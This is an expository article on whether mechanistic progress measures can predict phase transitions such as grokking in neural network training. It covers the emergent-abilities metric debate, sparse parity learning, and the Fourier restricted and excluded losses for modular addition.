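# Mechanistic progress measures as predictors of phase transitions in neural network training

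## Progress measures, phase transitions and what counts as predicting one

A neural network usually improves gradually as it trains, but some abilities appear abruptly after a long period when the usual curves barely move. A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly before or beneath such a jump and is causally linked to it. It is mechanistic when researchers derive it from an understanding of the computation the network is learning. Researchers have used mechanistic measures to explain some jumps in fine detail, but it is much less clear whether they can use them to predict a jump before it happens. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge that nearly all the evidence comes from analyzing finished runs.

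### How a network trains

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the network's predictions get worse. For language models, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

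In one training step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network, works out the gradient (the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the loss fastest) and moves the weights a little the opposite way. Many recipes add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. With weights $\theta$, gradient $g$, learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the update is

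$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

The first term, weight decay, keeps changing the network even when the loss and its gradient have fallen almost to zero.

Researchers hold back some examples as test data (or validation data), which never contribute to the gradient. A network can do well on its training data by memorising them, so only its performance on the test data shows whether it has learned something general. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Researchers usually compute progress measures on a series of checkpoints, so the spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely they can date a change. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, meaning the initial weights and the order of the data. Runs with the same settings but different seeds produce different networks.

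Most of the research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer's embedding turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. For each position in the text, attention heads compute how much weight to give the earlier positions and copy information from them accordingly. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers then process the vector at each position separately, using simple units called neurons. The model finally outputs logits, one number for every possible next token, which a standard formula converts into probabilities.

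### Phase transitions and grokking

In this field, a phase transition, or "phase change", is an abrupt change in what a network does or how it computes over a short stretch of training. The term is a loose analogy with physics. Barez and colleagues use it broadly, for qualitative shifts in behaviour or in internal representations, and do not assume that the two shift together. Prediction is conceivable only because they may shift at different times, so that a mechanism could be measured before the behaviour changes.

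Safety researchers care about when phase transitions happen because a model could acquire a dangerous ability abruptly. Tests that found no such ability in intermediate checkpoints would then give little assurance about the final model. A reliable forecast would let developers test for the ability, add safeguards or stop the run before it appears.

The best-known abrupt transition is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises to unseen data only much later, often suddenly. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables, with each number written as an arbitrary symbol so that the networks couldn't tell from the input that 5 is next to 4. For division modulo 97, they trained on half of the table's 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. Training accuracy came close to 100%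 in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half showed very little sign of generalisation until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell.

Power and colleagues chose conditions that made this delay extreme, leaving out weight decay for that run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Such delays were typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise; with more data, the two curves rose more or less together. On a different task, composing permutations of five objects, they trained on 25 to 30% of the table and found that a 1% cut in the training data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. The length of the plateau therefore depends heavily on the settings, and a rule of thumb from one setup will give the wrong time for the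 jump in another. For the operation $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the networks memorised their training data but never generalised within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table to learn from.

### What makes a quantity a progress measure

The idea that a flat curve can hide steady progress goes back to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022). It studied parity, a task on which the error stays flat for most of training while the network makes continual progress that does not show in the loss or the error. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) built on this idea and defined progress measures as quantities that precede the phase transition, are causally linked to it and vary more smoothly than the behaviour does. Later work mostly uses this definition.

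Each of these conditions matters. The total electricity use of a training run rises smoothly and precedes every transition, but it is not a progress measure because the network's behaviour does not depend on it. A quantity that jumps at the same moment as the behaviour only measures the same jump in another way. Smoothness is the easiest condition to drop, at least for practical purposes. An abrupt internal change that reliably came 5,000 steps before a new ability would be a useful warning, though the earlier jump would still need explaining.

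The causal link is the hard part to establish. Researchers usually test it with ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of the network's computation to see what depends on it. Nanda and colleagues did this for modular addition and found that deleting a handful of components from the network's output made its performance much worse, while deleting all the others slightly improved it. But ablating a finished network shows only that the finished ability depends on the part. To show that the part's formation made the ability appear, researchers have to interfere with that formation during training, as Barez and colleagues point out.

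Many ordinary quantities fall smoothly, but a mechanistic measure also explains why a jump happens. Nanda and colleagues give the example of cross-entropy, which declines smoothly as language models get bigger, even where benchmark scores jump. It doesn't explain those jumps. However, researchers typically work out the mechanism from the finished network and then apply the resulting measure to earlier checkpoints. If the measure depends on facts about the final network, nobody can compute it during training.

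### Three degrees of prediction

The word "predict" covers claims of very different strength here, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

A retrospective account explains a transition using information that exists only after it has happened. To succeed, it has to show that the measure moved smoothly before the jump and that the ability depends on what the measure tracks. Such an account can be excellent science without giving any warning of the transition. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they lack "a general notion of criticality" that would let them predict when the transition will come.

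A leading indicator is a signal that an observer can compute from the run so far and that changes before the transition. Its lead time is the number of training steps between the signal and the transition, and it has to be long enough to use. Fifty steps of warning are too few for a developer who saves a checkpoint every thousand steps. An indicator should also be judged by its false alarms, which are signals on runs where the transition never comes. Many studies cannot measure these because they include only runs with a transition. In the arithmetic tables, for example, perfect training accuracy came long before generalisation in the division task, but it was a false alarm for $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, where the networks also memorised their data but did not go on to generalise.

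A forecast is a statement, made before the transition, of when it will come, with an error range and a known rate of false alarms. The forecaster has to fix the forecasting rule and its thresholds before testing them on new runs. The rule should also beat the simple baseline of guessing that the transition will come at the same step as in the last run. That baseline may do rather well, because Barez and colleagues cite work by van der Wal and colleagues, who found that abilities generally emerge at similar stages across seeds, although some runs differ substantially. Changing the settings is therefore a better test than changing only the seed, which is an easy one.

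How many false alarms are tolerable depends on their consequences. For the related problem of forecasting which training texts a model will memorise, Biderman and colleagues argued, according to the same survey, that misses are the worse error, because a miss means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a trial run that uses little compute. Halting a very large run on a false alarm would be a more serious error.

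### Jumps that come from the metric

Some reported jumps may not need predicting, because the scoring method produced them. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) raises this objection to the "emergent abilities" that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines as abilities absent from smaller models and present in larger ones.

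If a ten-token answer is marked right only when every token is right, and each token is independently correct with probability $p$, the answer is marked right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Between the second row and the last, the per-token figure rises by only 0.19, while the exact-match score rises from 0.11 to 0.90. A model with a true exact-match score of 0.001, as in the top row, will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten and will appear to have no ability.

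Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they replaced accuracy with the number of tokens one must change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. When they enlarged the test set, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the hand-labelled emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. They concede that real tokens are not independent, and they do not claim that genuine emergence is impossible. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, makes the same point more generally, that a hidden score can grow steadily with scale and still produce a sudden jump when it is measured against a pass mark.

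This is encouraging for anyone looking for progress measures, since it means that a smooth quantity can underlie a sharp one. But it does not explain away grokking. The answer in the division task is a single token, so there are no ten probabilities to multiply, and the jump appears in the test loss, which is already continuous. Parity is similar, with loss and error plateauing together. A smoother score would not remove the jump in these cases, so a progress measure has to be something other than another score of the model's answers.

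The objection also concerns jumps in ability across model sizes, whereas progress measures concern jumps during training. On a curve of ability against model size, each point is a separate, finished network, and the points can be far apart. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a case in which accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, with no models in between to show how steep the climb was. A transition during training happens inside one network, and researchers can find the step at which it occurs by saving more checkpoints. Evidence about one kind of jump does not automatically apply to the other.

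Later evidence is mixed. The reply most relevant to training time is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024). Du and colleagues scored intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, using accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (a squared error on probabilities). All three improved sharply once the pre-training loss dropped below a certain value. The loss is therefore a crude signal of when the ability will appear, but it does not explain why the ability appears at that value.

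Berti and colleagues also criticise the substitute metric because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. This criticism is fair if the metric is meant to measure arithmetic, but it matters less if the aim is to find a quantity that changes early. The same survey describes a 2025 study by Sun and Wang that supports the sceptics. It covered several thousand models on public leaderboards and found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks. Pooling so many different models would blur jumps that occur at different sizes in different families, so the study is weaker evidence against jumps than it looks.

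In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many small transformers that differed only in seed and found that the outcomes fell into two clusters, roughly failures and successes. The clusters remained under a continuous score, the largest loss on any single token. According to Berti and colleagues, the chance of landing in the successful cluster grows smoothly with model size, although individual runs still fall into one cluster or the other. In this regime, a signal that depends only on settings other than the seed can give the odds of a transition but cannot identify which runs will undergo it.

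*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracks continuous quantities during training and reports simultaneous breaks in several statistics of a small model's language, including word length and vocabulary. This is evidence that the breaks are not purely an artefact of scoring. Because they coincide, none of them can be used to predict the others. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and leave open which of the rest reflect a real change of mechanism.

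Averaging can also hide a jump, just as a pass mark can make gradual progress look like one. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the changes in loss along different directions in weight space and grouped the examples whose losses changed together. In synthetic arithmetic and in English text, they found breakthroughs that were not visible in the total loss. A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that no abrupt change is happening, and a forecaster has to specify in advance which ability and which curve the forecast is about.

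## Parity learning, where theory explains the delay

Sparse parity is the abruptly learned task for which theory comes closest to predicting the delay before learning. Computer scientists had already worked out how hard the task is for a broad class of algorithms, so Barak and colleagues could compare the training times of real networks with a known limit.

### A label that no smaller group of bits reveals

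Each input is a list of $n$ bits, and each bit is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Before training, the experimenter picks a hidden subset $S$ of $k$ bits. The label is the product of those bits:

$$y = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

The network sees only inputs and labels, and has to work out which $k$ bits matter. Take $n = 5$, $k = 2$ and a hidden subset made of bits 1 and 3. The input (−1, +1, +1, −1, −1) has the label (−1) × (+1) = −1, and the other three bits are irrelevant. There are four equally likely cases:

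| Bit 1 | Bit 3 | Label | Does bit 1 match the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | no |

Bit 1 matches the label half the time, and so does bit 2, which does not affect the label. For a parity of any size, a guess that leaves out even one hidden bit is right only half the time, because that bit flips the label half the time. A learner that has found two of three hidden bits therefore gets the same score as one that has found none.

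Parity is hard for gradient descent even when there is enough data to identify the right subset. With $n = 50$ and $k = 3$ there are 19,600 possible subsets, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so twenty examples are usually enough for a learner that checks every subset. Gradient descent instead uses averages over examples, and all the wrong subsets look alike in those averages. Theorists model this with statistical queries, where the learner can ask only for averages that contain some error. When that error is constant, the learner needs on the order of $n^k$ queries.

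Labels without noise are an exception, because Gaussian elimination, a method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the subset quickly from raw examples. Barak and colleagues doubted that networks learn this way, and tested it by flipping labels at random. A network with 100 hidden neurons still learned the 50-bit, $k = 3$ task with 49% of the labels flipped, given enough training steps.

### The plateau

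Barak and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 neurons, single neurons with unusual activation functions, small transformers, and networks that multiply several weighted sums together. The inputs had 10, 20 or 30 bits, the hidden subsets had two to four bits, and the batches had 1 to 1,024 examples. In every main configuration, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of four learning rates. That is a lenient standard, but nearly every run succeeded at larger batch sizes. The transformers needed batches of at least 16 examples.

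In most of the curves, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly. Every step used fresh random examples, so the networks had nothing to memorise and this plateau is not grokking. Grokking did occur when Barak and colleagues reused a limited training set.

On small instances, training time grew roughly as $n^{\alpha k}$, where $\alpha$ is a small constant that depends on the architecture. Each extra hidden bit therefore multiplied training time by about $n^{\alpha}$, and the theoretical limit also grows by a power of $n$ with each bit.

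Barak and colleagues found evidence against the idea that the network wanders at random until it finds the answer. A random search is most likely to succeed on its first try, but none of their million runs finished near the start. Random search should also speed up in proportion to the number of neurons, but they saw no such speed-up in networks of up to three million neurons. Widening the networks only reduced the number of very slow runs.

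The plateau depends on the network as well as the task. In two-layer networks with 1,000 neurons, each raising its input to the $k$-th power, error fell steadily from the start when the batches were large.

### Where the signal comes from

The explanation begins with the very first gradient. Consider one neuron with a ReLU activation, which passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1, and the loss is minus the label times the output. Gradient descent then pushes weight $i$ in proportion to

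$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\;\mathbb{1}[x_1 + \dots + x_n \ge 0]\,\big]$$

which is the average of $y\,x_i$, counting only the inputs whose bits have a non-negative sum.

Since $x_i \times x_i = 1$, multiplying the label by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits, while multiplying by an irrelevant bit leaves a product of $k+1$ bits. The gradient on each weight therefore depends on how strongly such a product correlates with the sign of the sum, and shorter products correlate more strongly. These correlations are Fourier coefficients of the majority function, and Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between the coefficients for $k-1$ and $k+1$ bits the Fourier gap.

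In the five-bit example, the push on each relevant weight is 0.1875 and the push on each irrelevant one is 0.0625 in size. With 51 bits and $k = 4$, the same formula gives about 0.00115 and 0.00007. The relevant weights get a push 16 times as strong, but it is tiny, and it shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(k-1)/2}$ as $n$ grows. (For odd $k$ the coefficients vanish by symmetry, so the neuron also needs a bias term, a constant added to its input.)

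A real batch gives only a noisy estimate of these pushes, so each weight behaves like a random walk, with a slight steady drift if the weight is relevant. In the 51-bit case, each example adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7 to each weight. After $N$ examples, the drift has added up to $0.00115N$ and the noise to about $0.7\sqrt{N}$. The two are equal at roughly 380,000 examples, or 12,000 steps with batches of 32, and the relevant weights take much longer to stand out from the other 47. In general, the delay arises because the number of examples needed grows as one over the gap squared, which is about $n^{k-1}$.

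A single neuron cannot compute the parity, but a second layer can combine several neurons to compute it once their relevant weights have outgrown all the irrelevant ones. Progress does not show up in the loss until then.

The speed of the fall that follows is easiest to understand in an idealised network that Barak and colleagues analysed exactly. It divides the bits into $k$ groups with one hidden bit in each, takes a weighted sum over each group and multiplies the sums. The gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, so they speed each other up. With $k = 3$ and all weights starting at 1, each relevant weight $w$ grows at the rate $w^2$, so $w = 1/(1-t)$. It takes half a unit of time to grow from 1 to 2, a quarter to grow from 2 to 4, and an eighth to grow from 4 to 8.

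Meanwhile the irrelevant weights stay at 1 and mask the relevant one until it is large enough. With 100 bits per group, the error stays above 49% for about 70% of the time needed to reach a perfect solution, and with 10,000 bits per group, for about 97%. Barak and colleagues proved that this share approaches 100% as the groups grow, for any $k \geq 3$.

### The hidden progress measure

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure more loosely than later work does. In their appendix it is any function of the training state that helps to predict the time remaining until the network solves the task. They point out that this admits trivial cases: for an algorithm that works through a fixed list of subsets, the step count qualifies. So the definition matters less than the measure they chose, which is the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value:

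$$\rho_t = \lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert_\infty = \max_i \,\lvert w_{t,i} - w_{0,i} \rvert$$

The measure $\rho$ follows from the random-walk picture. With noise alone, the largest movement would grow like $\sqrt{t}$, but a drifting weight moves in proportion to $t$ and so eventually exceeds the noise. In the experiments, $\rho$ climbs steadily while loss and accuracy are flat. Barak and colleagues also plotted $\rho$ for networks training on random labels, where there is nothing to learn, and the curve looked different. These networks are an early example of capability-blocked runs, which are built so that the ability cannot form.

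They did not try to describe the curve of $\rho$ mathematically. The Fourier gap also changes during training. In a single neuron with a sine activation, it started positive and grew, which the random-walk argument does not explain.

### Where the argument stops holding

The proof covers less than the experiments do. The main theorem for ordinary two-layer networks assumes an even $k$, starting weights of exactly +1 or −1, and a batch on the order of $n^k$ examples. A batch that large reveals the hidden bits in a single step, so the long delay does not occur in the theorem's setting.

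The choice of starting weights matters. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that for weighted majorities, where the weights are unequal, the Fourier coefficients are on average exponentially small in $k$. Barak and colleagues had measured the gaps for Gaussian and uniform starting weights with 15 bits, and a fair share were comparable to the gap for equal weights. Both results can be true because exponential decay in $k$ has little effect when $k$ is 3 or 4, but the argument doesn't carry over to large hidden subsets.

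The finding that width gives no parallel speed-up also doesn't hold in every setting. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) studied a fixed dataset and neurons whose starting weights are mostly zero. In this setting, extra width does act as parallel search, because a wider network is more likely to contain a neuron with good starting weights.

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, combine width and training time in one formula. They define effective width as roughly the number of different directions among the neurons' responses, so a thousand near-copies of one neuron count as one. For parity, the number of examples times the effective width must reach about $n^{k-1}$ before the gradient contains any information about the target. For a narrow network, this agrees with the $n^{k-1}$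 examples from the drift argument.

Their experiments agree with the formula for $k = 3$, but only between 5 and 11 bits, which is little evidence for a scaling law. The formula also assumes that noisy gradients add up cleanly over many steps, which is exactly true only while the weights don't change. Barak and colleagues found that the exponent in their own power law got worse for larger $n$, and they guessed that the same assumption was failing because the weights moved.

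The length of the plateau also depends on the optimizer and the batch size. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) proves that a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient needs about $k \log n$ steps if each batch holds about $n^{k-1}$ examples. The total number of examples is still very large, but a plot against steps would show hardly any plateau.

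The order of the data can matter even more. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that standard networks need at least on the order of $n^{k-1}$ steps when the examples are independent. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) proves that a two-layer network with a suitable loss can learn any parity in a number of steps proportional to $n$, for fixed $k$, when the inputs come from a random walk, so that each resembles the one before.

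### Could anyone have predicted the jump?

The parity work gives a convincing retrospective account of training on small instances. It explains what the network accumulates during the plateau, why this progress cannot appear in the loss, and why the plateau ends abruptly.

One advantage of $\rho$ as a leading indicator is that an observer can compute it without knowing the hidden subset, whereas the measures for modular addition depend on facts about the finished network. But $\rho$ also rises on random labels, only more slowly, so the observer needs some idea of the noise level to interpret a rise. Barak and colleagues gave no threshold, lead time or false-alarm rate.

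Other early signals in parity learning are weaker than they look. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026) studies transformers that output 12 bits at once. Single-bit accuracy is rising well before whole-block accuracy first reaches 0.8. Some of that lead arises because a block counts as correct only if every bit is correct. The analysis also aligns runs by when they cross 0.8, which isn't known during training.

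The theory gives the power of $n$ for the time of the jump but not the constant factor, and a forecaster who extrapolated from small instances would predict the jump too early on large ones. The time also varies between runs. Barak and colleagues found that it depends heavily on the initial weights and rather little on which examples the network sees. One could therefore estimate when a run will jump by first training a copy from the same initial weights on different data, but this would require a full extra run.

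Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, show that theory can sometimes predict learning times to better than an order of magnitude. They replaced a two-layer network with a differential equation in a few variables and used it to calculate them for simple polynomial targets on Gaussian inputs. One target was the product of two coordinates, the Gaussian counterpart of a parity with $k = 2$. According to the equation, this target takes $\sqrt{2}$ times as long to learn as the square of a single coordinate, and the trained networks matched this prediction. The predictions are less accurate on targets where individual neurons specialise strongly.

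All of these calculations start from the target function. For parity, the forecaster has to know that the label is a product of $k$ bits, and anyone who knows that can find the subset from a few dozen examples without training a network. Developers worried about an unexpected ability in a language model have no such formula.

Predicting only the order in which abilities appear may be easier than predicting when they appear. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained one network on 64 two-bit parity tasks at once, with some tasks appearing far more often than others. Each task's loss dropped sharply at its own time, and the more frequent tasks were generally learned first (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time). Because the frequencies are known before training starts, they can be used to predict this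 order, though only among tasks of equal difficulty. When Minniti and colleagues built some tasks out of others, changing the frequencies could reverse whether the network learned the component or the task built on it first. The weighted average of the 64 losses fell smoothly over a period about 23 times as long as the typical single-task drop, so the separate drops were not visible in the total loss.

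## Modular addition and the Fourier measures of grokking

Barak and colleagues derived their progress measure for parity from theory. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues instead trained a small transformer until it grokked, reverse-engineered the algorithm it had learned, and built two progress measures from that algorithm. Few transitions have such a complete explanation, so this is a good case for examining how much an explanation helps with prediction.

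Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It reads the tokens $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and has to output the answer $c$. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Every batch contained the whole training set, so each epoch was one training step. The optimizer was AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.

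Training accuracy soon reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%.

### Addition as rotation

The network solves the task by turning numbers into angles. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, it places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Adding 113 to a number moves it $k$ full turns around the circle, back to the same point, so sums with the same remainder after division by 113 share a position.

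The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with the standard identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

It then scores every candidate answer $c$ by how close its angle is to the angle of the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

A cosine is largest at an angle of zero, so the right answer gets the highest score.

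Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. At frequency 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. The number 5 sits at 257° and the number 4 at 206°. Their sum is 463°, and removing one full turn leaves 103°, which is the position of 2. The scores at all three possible frequencies are:

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
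| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores highest, but its neighbours score 0.62. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5.

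With a single frequency, the best wrong answers score closer to the correct one as the modulus grows. At modulus 113 and frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores from the two frequencies leaves it far below the correct answer. A network could also widen a small gap by scaling up all its scores, but that takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises.

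### Evidence from the finished network

Nanda and colleagues looked for this algorithm with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Modulus 113 allows 56 distinct frequencies. Only six had a noticeable size in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five, called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The algorithm requires products of cosines and sines, which attention can compute because a head multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight. In two of the four heads, both factors were waves at one shared frequency, so the head's output contained the required products. In the MLP layer, Nanda and colleagues fit 433 of the 512 neurons with products of sines and cosines at one frequency, and each fit explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity.

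They then replaced or deleted parts of the network and measured the loss:

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosine scores | 0.00000005 |
| Delete everything from the logits except the key frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Delete the ten directions in the MLP output that carry the key frequencies | 5.27 |

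Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so the network in the last row does worse than chance. The improvements in the middle rows are large in relative terms but hardly affect the answers, since accuracy was already 100%. They show that the network did not need anything outside the five key frequencies. Deleting any one of those frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly.

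Four more runs with different seeds gave the same result with different frequencies. Each run used only three or four frequencies, and deleting them raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

### Restricted and excluded loss

The two progress measures apply these deletions to every checkpoint. For each candidate answer, the logits form a 113 × 113 grid with one entry per pair $(a, b)$. A two-dimensional Fourier transform expresses the grid as a sum of 12,769 waves.

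Nanda and colleagues compute the restricted loss after setting everything to zero except the constant term and the waves that make up $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ for the key frequencies. By the identities above, the cosine and sine each consist of two products, which makes four waves per frequency and twenty in all. A low restricted loss means that the network already contains a working version of the Fourier algorithm, though it may contain other mechanisms too.

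The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorised answers follow no simple wave pattern and should spread thinly over all the frequencies, so deleting a few should barely affect them. A network that has only memorised its data should therefore have a low excluded loss and a high restricted loss, and a network that relies on the Fourier algorithm should have the reverse.

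### Three phases of training

The two losses divide the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

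The grokking transition comes after the network has built most of the Fourier algorithm. Throughout circuit formation, the network shifts from memorised answers to this algorithm on its training pairs. The training loss does not show the shift because both methods give the right answers on those pairs.

On unseen pairs, the memorised part adds noise that drowns out the algorithm. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, the network could generalise before the unmodified network did. Test accuracy jumps during cleanup, when the network loses the memorised part. A third quantity, the Gini coefficient, supports this interpretation. It measures inequality, in this case how strongly a weight matrix concentrates on a few frequencies, and it rose slowly at first and then sharply during cleanup.

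### What weight decay does

When two solutions fit the training data equally well, weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights. Nanda and colleagues argue that memorising needs larger weights as the training set grows, because the network must store each pair, while the size of the weights the Fourier algorithm needs doesn't depend on the number of pairs. With enough data, the Fourier algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising.

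The experiments mostly fit this account. Without weight decay, the network never grokked and its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests it never built the circuit. Weaker weight decay delayed grokking. When 60% or more of the pairs were in the training set, the network generalised straight away, and with 10% or 20% it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

Changing the modulus moved these boundaries. At modulus 53, networks trained on 30% of the table, only about 840 pairs, never generalised at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5. At modulus 401, networks trained on the same fraction generalised immediately at all six weight decays that Nanda and colleagues tried, so there was no delay to predict.

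Like weight decay, dropout can produce grokking, and it did so in several runs. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not produce grokking, possibly because it pushes the network to use few neurons, and the Fourier algorithm works poorly with few neurons.

Two later papers study weight decay more directly. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) simulates a network that has already reached zero training loss and can only move towards smaller weights. The network generalised after about 1,000 steps and arranged the numbers in circles. This supports the view that shrinking the weights is enough to produce the delayed jump in generalisation, although the simulation uses approximate equations. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as a threshold that determines whether Fourier structure forms. If so, a small change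 in weight decay near the threshold can decide whether a run ever groks.

### How much warning the losses give

In the main run, the excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 epochs before the test loss fell. The restricted and excluded losses both change more smoothly than test performance, and ablations link the circuit they track to the trained network's ability to do modular addition. This is among the field's best retrospective accounts of a phase transition.

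Using the losses as a warning during training is harder, because the key frequencies come from the finished network and differ between seeds, so they cannot be reused from an earlier run. Nanda and colleagues suggest a workaround in a footnote. At each checkpoint, one can delete each of the 56 frequencies in turn and take the largest of the 56 resulting excluded losses. They report that the resulting curves look broadly similar to the original ones, but the paper does not include them. This version can be computed during a run, but the observer must already know that networks solve the task with Fourier waves, which has to be learned by reverse-engineering an earlier network.

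Another way to avoid using the final weights is to define the two losses from the task's rule. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) does this for a task whose answers form a checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid. The pattern to keep or delete is fixed before training, but the observer has to know the rule.

The timing of the jump is harder to predict. In all five original seeds, memorisation ended by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied. A rising excluded loss therefore shows that the network is building a circuit, but not how long that will take. Nanda and colleagues give no threshold for either loss at which the jump should be expected.

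*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) measures how many steps before grokking the restricted and excluded losses reach the midpoint of their change. It uses 29 runs that grokked, with a checkpoint every 250 steps. The restricted loss reached its midpoint 1,966 steps before grokking on average, with a spread of 647 steps between runs. The excluded loss reached its midpoint 1,026 steps before on average, with a spread of 646. If those spreads are standard deviations and the leads are roughly normally distributed, then in about one run in eighteen the excluded loss would reach its midpoint only at or after grokking.

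Even these leads can be calculated only after a run ends, because the midpoint depends on the loss's final value and on a window of 3,000 steps around the moment of grokking. A run that never groks has no such window, so the rule cannot date a signal in it and therefore cannot yield a false-alarm rate.

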